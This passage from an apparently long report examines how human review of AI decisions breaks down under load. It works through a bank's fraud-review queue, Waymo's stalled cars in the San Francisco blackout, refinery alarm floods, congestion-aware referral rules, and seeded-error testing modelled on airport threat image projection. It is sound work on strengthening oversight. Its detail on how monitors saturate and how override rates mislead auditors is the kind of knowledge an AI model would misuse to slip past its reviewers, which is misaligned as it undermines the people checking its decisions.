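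A monthly average would not show this. Suppose the bank has one such surge a month, its AI makes errors at twice its usual rate during those two hours, and reviewers take the oldest cases first. The AI makes 60 errors in the surge, and reviewers stop about four. Over the whole month they stop about 33% of errors, so the bank would meet a 30% limit. The model claim excludes the surge, because it covers only hours with no more than 60 referrals.

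### When stopping blocks the road

Waymo's driverless cars had a more cautious default. A car that sent a confirmation request to a remote worker waited until it got an answer. On 20 December 2025, this left cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco.

A fire at an electricity substation that Saturday cut power to nearly a third of the city, including many of its traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed.

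City agencies gave their own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
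| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests surge | Waymo |
| After 5:14 p.m. | A stalled car stops an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a car blocking a fire crew's route and wait on hold for at least eight minutes | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

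Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The company says the stop total includes ordinary traffic delays and so doesn't measure how much its cars disrupted traffic. An outsider would need the number of confirmation requests and the time workers took to answer them to judge the queue, but Waymo gives neither. SFCTA probably mistook stops for cars when it said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It also counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand.

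The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. SFMTA says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but it believes many incidents went unrecorded because staff were too busy.

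The blackout overloaded both the queue of requests from Waymo's cars and the hotline meant as a fallback for dealing with stuck cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar problem had occurred on a smaller scale in June 2025, when the city's dispatchers made five calls over 38 minutes without getting an effective response. An operator that relies on a second team when its first is overwhelmed should check whether one event could overload both.

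Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure, according to Fortune. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The timeline supports this, because the ambulance and the fire crew both met stalled cars after requests surged but before the suspension. An earlier suspension wouldn't have solved everything, though, because cars already on the road still had to get past dark traffic lights to reach a depot, and the reports peaked after the service had closed. Closing the intake stops a backlog from growing, but the existing cases still have to be cleared.

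In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions the default, arguing that a car paused in a live traffic lane hasn't reached a safe state. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculated that poor sorting of requests could have made delays worse than the shortage of workers alone would have. If five cars are stuck behind one, answering the front car first may free all six, but a simple queue wouldn't account for this. Nobody outside Waymo knows how its queue worked that evening.

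The same default can therefore be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Besanson's SARC design denies a purchase when nobody rules on it in time, and the buyer can order again later. A car that refuses to enter an intersection still has to stop somewhere, which may be dangerous. For a machine that is already moving, the safe default may be another action, such as pulling over, which the operator has to build in advance.

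### What changed after the blackout

Waymo gives its cars information about power cuts, which reduces their requests. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adjusting them to its current scale.

Cutting requests is reasonable if the remote workers nearly always said yes, but it removes a useful check if they often told cars not to cross. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how often workers refused.

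At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. SFCTA reports that Waymo wouldn't disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would have more capacity. In its filing, the company had argued that the event raised no safety issue for the CPUC's new rules to address. The city, by contrast, wants compulsory emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations, and Koopman said regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

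California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, though it had begun work on them well before the blackout. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists a 30-second limit for answering emergency services, training standards for remote workers, and a power to limit a company's fleet. It also says companies must direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The announcement doesn't mention a time limit for answering requests from the cars.

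Companies must also report "immobilizations". The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines these as stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves or drives the car. A car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove on after a reviewer answered wouldn't count. If the blackout happened again, at most about 63 of its 1,593 stops would be reported.

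Soon after the new limits took effect, Waymo's cars added to gridlock around the Fourth of July fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie, citing reports, wrote that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Smith told the station that keeping the cars away from major events could work in the short term but not permanently, because a hospital technician still has to get to work. In August, the state nevertheless allowed Waymo to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

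Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. An operator has hours to cut its intake when a storm is forecast, but it can't do this before a substation fire, which comes without warning.

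### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

People who run process plants learned about overloaded operators long before anyone sent AI exceptions to a queue. On 24 July 1994, an explosion hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE says staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. Its investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

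No operator could have read every alarm, let alone acted on it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other causes, including poor maintenance and control screens that gave no overview of the process. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. A refinery unit has a tested way to stop, and stopping would have been safer here. More operators at the console might have helped a little, but most of those alarms needed removing.

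Engineers have since adopted limits on how many alarms one operator should get. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them from two industry guides:

- In steady operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes. More than two is poor.
- In the worst ten minutes, the number should be no higher than ten. More than 20 is poor.
- A flood starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.
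- The system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.
- Only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority.

The steady limit is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, act, and see the plant respond. By the same reasoning, HSE says each alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

The bank can use this reasoning, but it needs its own numbers. During the surge, each of its five reviewers gets four cases every ten minutes, well under the alarm limit of ten. But a review takes four minutes, so a reviewer can finish only two and a half cases in that time. The IChemE Safety Centre warns other industries to recalibrate its figures, which suit large plants with central control rooms.

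Two features transfer more easily. The rate that marks the start of a flood differs from the rate that marks its end, so a system near the limit doesn't keep switching in and out of emergency mode. The 1% target also limits the share of time the system may be overloaded. If the bank works 2,000 hours a year and has a two-hour surge every month, it spends 1.2% of its time in surge, which exceeds the target even without counting recovery time.

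### Referring fewer cases as the line grows

A fixed referral threshold takes no account of any of this, because it sends the same kinds of case to reviewers whether nobody is waiting or 90 people are. Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm, BACID, that raises the bar as the line gets longer. It refers a post only if the loss that review could avoid is greater than the congestion the post would add:

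> refer the case if w × expected loss without review > number of similar cases already waiting

The expected loss is the total harm over the time people will view the post. The number of similar cases waiting is a proxy for congestion, since each new arrival delays those behind it. The operator chooses *w*, which sets how long a queue the operator will tolerate for a given loss.

In the earlier bank example, a small type A payment has a 30% chance of a £50 loss, so its expected loss is £15. A large type B payment has a 2% chance of a £20,000 loss, so its expected loss is £400. If *w* is 0.01 per pound, the rule refers type A only when no type A case is waiting (0.01 × 15 = 0.15, which is more than 0 but less than 1). It refers type B as long as fewer than four are waiting. In a surge, the rule therefore stops referring small payments almost immediately but continues to refer large ones.

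The value of *w* has to fit the deadline. Four type B reviews of eight minutes each take five reviewers about six and a half minutes. Doubling *w* would allow eight in line, which would take almost 13 minutes, so some would expire. Missing the deadline matters more for payments than for posts. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, so late review still prevents some of it, but late review of a released payment prevents nothing.

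When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks a case from the type with the most cases waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal plan that has the same limited reviewers but no queueing delays. They prove that regret can grow in proportion to the time posts stay online if software decides everything or if every post goes to moderators. BACID's guaranteed upper limit on regret grows only with the square root of that time, and no deterministic rule can do fundamentally better. If posts stayed online 100 times as long, the limit would rise about tenfold instead of 100-fold.

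The evidence on fixed thresholds comes from simulations. BACID did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion, even when those rules could adapt to changing arrivals and staffing. Fixed thresholds overload moderators when borderline posts are common and leave them underused when such posts are rare.

One of their examples shows how averages can mislead. All the posts arrive in the first part of a period and all the reviewers in the last part, with a gap as long as a post's lifetime between them. Total review capacity equals total arrivals, but no rule can get any post reviewed in time.

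The model assumes that reviewers make no errors and that the operator can estimate the loss or learn it from reviewed cases. A new scam can break the second assumption, because the AI may give the fraudulent payments a low expected loss, and BACID would then drop them first. The bank should therefore reserve a few places in the queue for cases picked at random from those it would otherwise drop.

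### The bank's rules for a surge

With its six reviewers, the bank could first try to save time by dropping the recorded reasons and first answers. That would raise capacity only from 81 cases an hour to about 85, so it keeps them. Its written rules are:

1. Software counts referrals every ten minutes and declares a surge at 20 or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every six working days. At double volume, the software would raise the alarm within 20 minutes nearly four times in five.
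2. Two trained reviewers from another team join within 15 minutes, which raises capacity to about 108 cases an hour.
3. The referral rule admits about 85 cases an hour, ranked by expected loss, with five of those places for randomly chosen cases.
4. The clock stops while a reviewer has a case open.
5. If the AI wants to release more than £5,000 to a new account and nobody has reviewed the payment in time, the bank holds it and tells the customer. In other cases the AI's decision stands.
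6. If more than 50 payments are on hold, the duty manager suspends the AI's decisions on the kind of payment causing the surge and tells those customers to expect a delay.
7. The surge ends after three counts in a row below 15.

The bank also adds a paragraph to its safety claim, since the existing one says nothing about hours with more than 60 referrals:

> Our promise to stop 30% of the AI's wrong decisions does not apply above 60 referrals an hour. We hold unreviewed payments of more than £5,000 to new accounts. Each month we report how many hours we spent above that limit, how many payments went through without the review our normal rule requires, and how long customers waited for the payments we held.

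## Testing review under volume spikes and pressure

The bank's surge rules specify who does what when referrals double, but they don't show whether reviewers will still catch errors. To find out, the bank has to give reviewers cases with known answers, first at normal volume and then under pressure.

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents produce work faster than people can check it. Scrutiny can fade long before anything visibly goes wrong. They advise operators to set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when work exceeds it. They also recommend placing known-bad outputs among the real approval requests and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Their report offers guidance without experimental results and gives no figure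 for the maximum load, so each operator has to find its own by testing.

### What each exercise can prove

| Exercise | What happens | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Managers and reviewers talk through a surge | Two rules conflict, or a task has no owner | Anyone would catch an error or act in time |
| Simulation | Reviewers work on prepared cases in a copy of the system | Detection changes with volume, staffing or pressure | People behave the same way when they don't know it is a test |
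| Replay | The copy runs the cases and arrival times of a real day | The team could, or couldn't, have handled that day | It could handle a surge unlike any in the records |
| Live drill | Test cases or alerts reach people on an ordinary shift, without warning | People, software and phones work together in real conditions | The team could handle triple volume, which the bank can't safely create |

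A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon and should come first, because it can expose an unworkable rule, such as one that needs the same person in two places, before anyone drills it. The computer simulation used for staffing can't replace any of these exercises, because it predicts waits but doesn't test whether people miss errors.

### Guns and knives that aren't there

Airports have used seeded errors in live work for at least two decades. Their technique, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system then records whether the security screener reports it.

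In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people went through security with prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

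However, screeners found projected threats more often than they found the smuggled items. Seeded errors can therefore help a bank compare reviewers or conditions, but the bank shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch 80% of seeds also catch 80% of real errors.

### Step 1: build cases with known answers

The bank can construct an error by taking a payment it has fully investigated and attaching the wrong decision. The AI's stated reasons must fit that decision, or the mismatch will reveal that the case is a test. Constructed errors can include scams the bank hasn't seen yet, but only those its test-writers can imagine.

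Past cases contain mistakes the AI made. Two investigators should judge each case separately, without a time limit and without seeing the AI's answer. If they disagree, the bank has to leave the case out, which makes the test somewhat easier than the real queue. The monthly investigation of 1,000 referred payments should already supply about 175 wrong decisions. The bank should include both errors its reviewers caught and errors they missed, because the test would be too easy with only caught errors and too hard with only missed ones.

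The test also needs correct AI decisions, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overruling everything. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because the airport's records didn't separate them from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. The bank can measure false overrides directly. If reviewers see 99 correct decisions and change none, the bank can be 95% confident that their false-override rate is no more than 3%.

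### How seeding goes wrong

Seeds can look like tests, as a projected bomb may when it lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from one airport and estimated that such misalignment raised a threat's detection rate by 6.5 percentage points. Only about one image in six had this fault, so it raised overall detection by about one point. The choice of bag mattered more, since detection was about ten points lower when the researchers left out simple bags, in which a threat is easier to see.

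A tidy payment record with one suspicious detail is the bank's equivalent of a simple bag, so the bank should put seeds in records as messy as those in which the AI makes real mistakes. Before using a batch, it can mix the seeds with real cases and ask experienced staff who won't take the test to pick out the fakes. If they do better than chance, the test-writers should rebuild the batch. Reviewers may also come to recognise old seeds, so the bank should never show a reviewer the same seed twice. Detection of projected threats rose over the airport study's four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screeners and how much from familiar images.

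Too many seeds can make reviewers more alert than usual, since people miss more of what they rarely see. In simulated video surveillance, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. The bank's 200 monthly seeds amount to nine or ten a day. Real errors make up 17.5% of referrals, and the seeds raise the total share of errors to only about 19%. But if a better AI left eight real errors a day in the queue, the same seeds would raise the share from under 2% to nearly 4%.

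The bank could then use fewer seeds a day and combine several months of results. It could also keep the higher rate permanently. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert, and the extra vigilance would help the bank's reviewers catch real errors too. The bank shouldn't seed heavily for one week and cite the result for the rest of the year.

Seeds can also harm customers if a test refuses an honest payment or releases a fraudulent one. At the airport, a screener who reports a projected threat has to inspect the bag again without the projected image. The bank can use dummy accounts that its payment system blocks, and have a tester answer if the reviewer rings the "customer". This would meet the EDPS condition that injected anomalies mustn't affect the public. Ten seeds a day take about 45 minutes of review time, which the bank has to staff.

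Finally, staff learn that someone is scoring them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, which gives them a reason to warn colleagues about seeds or reject anything odd. The bank should tell reviewers that seeds exist but not when they will appear, score false overrides as well as catches, and avoid tying pay to monthly scores. It should also delay feedback until the end of the shift. Airport screeners learn immediately whether a suspicious item was a projection, and Buser and colleagues warn that some may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports no projected threat.

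The monthly investigation checks the seed results, much as covert tests do at an airport. If reviewers catch 75% of seeds but only 60% of the real errors that investigators find, the bank should use 60% in its claim. Investigations can't replace seeds, because the bank can't make real errors appear during a test at double volume.

### Step 2: measure detection at normal load

The baseline is a live drill with six reviewers and at most 60 referrals an hour. For each seeded case, software records whether a reviewer opened it in time, whether she recognised the error and whether her correction would have taken effect.

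Some of the same cases should go to other reviewers, mixed in with the payments they already decide without seeing the AI's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, uses this unaided catch rate as the indicator of a reviewer's competence. If reviewers get 80% of the cases right without the AI's answer but catch only 60% of the errors when they see it, the AI is probably influencing them. If they get 60% either way, they may need better information or training.

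The number of seeds depends on what the bank wants to show. Aerospace companies often require inspectors to find cracks of a given size at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes the usual test, in which an inspector has to find 29 cracks out of 29. Someone who finds exactly 90% of cracks would have only a 4.7% chance of doing that (0.9 to the 29th power). A larger test can allow some misses:

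| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true detection rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |

Even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would usually fail these tests, so a fail means only that the bank hasn't shown 90% detection. The reviewer may still be achieving it.

The bank also has to choose the size of the test in advance, because extending it after a miss makes it easier to pass. ASTM describes a procedure in which an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks may try 17 more, and passes by finding all 17. With this second chance, an inspector whose true detection rate is exactly 90% would pass about 7% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

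The bank doesn't claim 90% detection, so it needs a different pass mark. Its rule refers 70% of wrong decisions, and the staffing formula implies that six reviewers with the redesigned duties decide about 84% of cases in time. To stop 30% of all errors, they must therefore recognise at least 51% of those they review:

> 0.30 / (0.70 × 0.84) = 0.51

With 200 seeds, reviewers would have to catch at least 115 for the bank to be 95% confident of that. A team that really catches 60% would pass nearly four times in five.

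### Why 29 catches by one reviewer aren't enough

The calculations assume that every seed is a separate trial with the same chance of success. If one reviewer catches all 29 seeds, the bank has good evidence about her but none about her six colleagues. NASA likewise applies the 90% standard to a specific inspector using a specific method.

Results from the same person tend to resemble each other because she has the same skill, habits and blind spots each time. In Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, differences between screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in whether they found a projected threat. Differences between one person's sessions accounted for another 3%. A standard correction shows what this does to a sample:

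> effective number of seeds = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the total number of seeds, *m* is the number each reviewer sees, and *r* measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If *r* is 0.1 and two reviewers see 41 seeds each, their 82 results count as only about 16 independent ones. If seven reviewers split the 82 seeds evenly, the results count as about 40.

This correction matters most if the bank wants to predict how other reviewers would do, such as next year's recruits. If its claim covers only the current seven and it tests them all equally, differences between reviewers matter much less. A single afternoon would still be a poor sample, because everyone might be tired or have just read a warning about the scam in the test. The bank should spread the seeds over several days and shifts.

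Seeds can also resemble each other, and ten versions of one scam mostly test whether reviewers know that scam. ASTM requires all 29 cracks to be of the same type and size, so a pass applies only to cracks of that type and size. If the bank wants to claim 90% detection for both fake invoices and wrongly refused salary payments, it needs 29 seeds of each.

Individual scores need even more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. The number needed rose to 189 as scores approached the maximum. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took about 160 to 320 projections. The bank's reviewers each see about 29 seeds a month, so one month's score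 is too unreliable to justify disciplining anyone.

### Step 3: add volume and pressure

The bank can't triple the volume of real payments to see what happens, so it takes reviewers off the live queue and tests them in a copy of the system. It should create these conditions separately:

| Condition | How to create it |
|---|---|
| Double or triple volume | 120 or 180 referrals an hour for two hours, with the surge rules in force |
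| Short staffing | Normal volume with four reviewers, who can finish only 54 cases an hour |
| Clustered fault | 15 wrongly refused salary payments from one employer within an hour |
| Waiting customers | Testers ring to ask where their money is, and a manager asks the team to shorten the queue |

The bank can then combine double volume, the clustered fault and the calls, because one faulty update could cause all three. Each reviewer should work in both calm and busy sessions, in varying order, with seeds assigned at random. The calm sessions must also use the copy, because if the bank compared a simulated surge with the live queue, it couldn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of reviewers knowing it was a test.

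The number of seeds needed in each condition depends on the fall the bank wants to detect:

> seeds per condition = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

In this formula, *p* is the detection rate in calm conditions, *q* is the rate in the surge and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall.

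| Calm detection rate | Surge detection rate | Seeds per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |

These numbers also assume independent results, so the bank should treat them as minimums. At double volume, the surge rule admits 85 cases an hour. If 17.5% of them are wrong, as in the normal queue, reviewers see about 15 errors an hour and would need about six and a half hours, or four two-hour sessions, to see 97. If the bank relied on real surges instead, with one two-hour surge a month and the usual rate of live seeding, it would need about three years to collect 82 results.

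The sessions should last as long as a real surge, because the effect of volume can take time to appear. Buser and colleagues had 22 screeners work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their detection rate fell over time only when images came quickly, and they also sped up. In an earlier study they cite, by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute had a detection rate of 94% at the start, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

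Pressure may matter less than who is on duty. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, compared 1,482 screeners' results in a quiet remote room and beside the security lane, amid noise and impatient passengers. Detection was better in the quiet room, but at a detection rate of around 90% the difference would be about one percentage point. High workload and long sessions also reduced detection, but all these effects were small compared with the differences between screeners. The results come from an airport's ordinary variation in workload and may not hold if workload suddenly triples.

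If the bank used a generic correction for stress instead of the measurements, it could justify very different results by choosing how to describe its surge. Bridges and colleagues, for example, double plant operators' failure rate for high stress but raise it tenfold when time is barely adequate.

For each condition, the bank should report both the detection rate and the share of all seeds stopped. Suppose it prepares 100 wrong decisions that its rule would normally refer:

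| | Normal volume | Triple volume |
|---|---|---|
| The referral rule admits | 100 | 47 |
| Reviewers decide in time | 84 | 45 |
| Reviewers recognise as wrong | 50 | 18 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |

At triple volume, reviewers stop 32 fewer errors. If they had still recognised 60% of the 45 errors they decided on, they would have stopped 27, so worse detection explains only nine of the 32. Reviewers didn't decide on the other 23 in time, mostly because the surge rule never admitted them, so training reviewers to concentrate under pressure wouldn't help with those.

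The clustered fault tests whether anyone notices the pattern, so the bank should count it as one event, not 15 catches. It may also expose a weakness in the rule that 20 overrides in an hour trigger an investigation. If reviewers recognise nine of the 15 wrong refusals on top of their usual eight overrides, the total is 17, which is too low to require an investigation. Allowing for chance, the fault would trigger one only about one time in four. The bank could set a separate, lower threshold for each kind of payment.

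### Step 4: let the clock run out

The next tests use dummy payments and real staff, as a live drill:

- Leave a £6,000 release to a new account unopened for ten minutes during a declared surge. The bank should hold it and send the customer's message to a tester.
- Leave a £50 release unopened. The AI's decision should stand.
- Call the two reserve reviewers without warning. They should be at work within 15 minutes.
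- Have a reviewer suspend one kind of payment, and count how many the AI still settles afterwards.
- Have the duty manager ignore the phone, and see who takes over.
- Restart the AI's decisions and check that no payment has gone out twice or disappeared.

Under the surge rule, each reviewer gets about 11 cases an hour when the reserves are available, close to the usual ten. That rises to 14 without the reserves, which is more than she can finish. The AI settles 25 payments a minute, so if a full suspension takes five minutes to take effect, another 125 go through.

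Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately breaking parts of the system by delaying responses, sending malformed messages and making services stop answering. The operator then measures whether the rest of the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. The bank could cut off its customer phone line during a drill to imitate Waymo's overloaded hotline in the San Francisco blackout.

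The bank could test reviewers' responses with drills like those used in chemical plants. The alarm drills described earlier took 10 to 15 minutes each and usually came with little warning. Bridges and colleagues report that staff resisted at first but came to welcome the drills, because colleagues who watched also relearned what to do. Drills can also reveal practical obstacles, such as a locked valve or missing wrench at a plant, or perhaps a reserve reviewer's expired password at the bank.

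A software default that does the same thing every time needs only a few trials, as long as they cover every type of payment. People are less consistent, so they need more. If the bank calls its reserves once a month, it will take almost two and a half years to collect the 29 results it needs to claim 90% reliability. Until then, the drills can expose failures but can't show that they are rare.

### Step 5: compare the results with the claim

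The bank should write down its pass marks and the consequences before anyone sees a result:

| Result | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 115 of 200 seeds at normal volume | Doesn't cite human review as a safeguard until the team passes a complete new test |
| Reviewers change more than 3% of known-correct decisions | Does the same, and looks for the kinds of case that cause false overrides |
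| Detection falls clearly at double volume | Admits fewer referrals per reviewer in a surge, and tests again at the new level |
| A payment that the bank should have held goes out | Stops the AI releasing payments of that kind until engineers fix the fault |
| Reserves arrive late | Leaves them out of the surge plan until they pass |

The 115-catch test is for deciding whether to start relying on the claim. After that, the claim's monthly rule applies, which uses the estimated share of errors stopped and doesn't require 95% confidence each month.

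The 30% promise doesn't apply above 60 referrals an hour, but tests at those volumes check the bank's other promises, such as holding large unreviewed payments. They also show whether 60 is the right limit. If six reviewers pass at 60 referrals an hour and fail at 75, the bank has evidence for a maximum of ten cases per reviewer per hour, which is the kind of limit Reid and colleagues want operators to set.

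After a failure, the bank has to change something before it tests again, and it needs new seeds. A team that falls just short of the standard has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it can take the test three times, that chance rises to about 14%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power-plant operators to take an annual test on abnormal procedures. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, suggests that a chemical plant may need one drill per operator per alarm each year, but could switch to another method, such as expert judgement, after a year or two. Switching is more reasonable for a compressor alarm, which may stay the same for years, than for an AI whose errors change with each update. The bank should repeat the full test every year and whenever it replaces the AI, the referral rule or the reviewers' screen.

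## Reading the records of a running queue

The bank tests its reviewers in full once a year, but its software records what they do all day. An auditor can use these records to look for problems between tests, or to judge a queue that nobody has tested. The ICO's *Human review* calls for a log of each reviewer's decisions, including overrides and the considerations behind them.

Six measures are worth calculating every month, and each can look healthy when the queue isn't.

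| Measure | Warning value at the bank | How it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest case | More than ten minutes, the decision deadline | If software removes expired cases, the line stays young however many expire. Passing a case to a colleague may also restart its clock |
| Share decided by default | Well above 16%, the share that six reviewers should miss | It falls if the bank refers fewer cases, or if reviewers click "agree" just before the deadline |
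| Time spent per case | Many decisions at 61 seconds, just after the "agree" button becomes active | Nine ten-second approvals and one review of 38 minutes average about four minutes |
| Override rate, by reviewer and hour | One reviewer far below colleagues with the same mix of cases, or a fall late in every shift | Good and bad overrides count the same |
| Reversals on appeal | A rising share of appeals that succeed | Most people never appeal |
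| Errors found in the random sample | More than about three per thousand payments that the AI settled alone | Investigators who rely on the AI's records repeat its mistakes |

### The same override rate with opposite results

The override rate is easy to calculate, so operators like to quote it. Of the 480 cases the bank refers each day, 84 are wrong. A team that caught 60% of those and wrongly changed 2% of the correct ones would change 58 decisions, or about 12%. A team that changed 58 cases at random would have the same override rate.

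| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 50 | 10 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 8 | 48 |
| Wrong decisions before review | 84 | 84 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 42 | 122 |

The careful team halves the number of wrong decisions and the random team raises it by almost half, yet their override rates are identical. The algebra shows why:

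> override rate = w × d + (1 − w) × f

Here *w* is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of right decisions that reviewers change. The formula assumes reviewers act on every error they recognise. An auditor who has only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Even if she knows *w* is 17.5%, the 58 changes could all be corrections, giving a detection rate of 69%, or all be mistakes, giving a rate of zero.

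So the override rate can't show that reviewers are good, but it can sometimes show that they are bad. Reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides, which gives an upper limit:

> share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / share of reviewed decisions that are wrong

If the bank's reviewers changed only 4% of decisions, they would be correcting at most 23% of the errors in the queue. But a low override rate may also mean that the AI has improved, so the auditor needs an independent figure for the share of queued decisions that are wrong. If a better AI left eight wrong decisions a day in the queue instead of 84, the careful team would make about 14 overrides, or 3%, while working as well as before.

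One day's records are also too few to compare reviewers. Each reviewer handles about 70 cases a day, so someone whose true override rate is 12% will, by chance, make between three and 14 overrides on most days. Over a month of 1,400 cases, her measured rate will usually fall between 10% and 14%. A reviewer who overrides 4% of cases over a month is doing something different from her colleagues, provided the software assigns cases at random. If she handles only salary payments, she may have easier cases.

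### Polish job centres

The Polish system for sorting unemployed people, mentioned earlier as an example of nominal review, had a very low override rate. It scored people by fixed rules, not with a model that learned from data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, it used 24 pieces of information to put each person in one of three groups. Clerks entered some of this information by matching people's spoken answers to a list, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

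Early figures suggest that clerks rejected the computer's choice in just under one case in 100. They could have corrected every error if half a per cent of the classifications were wrong, but would have corrected fewer than one in ten if 10% were wrong. Nobody published a reliable error rate, and it would be hard to measure because people can disagree about which group someone belongs in.

Other evidence makes the innocent explanation unlikely. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks had too little time and feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. Lack of time makes clerks less likely to notice errors, and fear stops them from acting on the errors they do notice, but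 both produce the same low number in the log.

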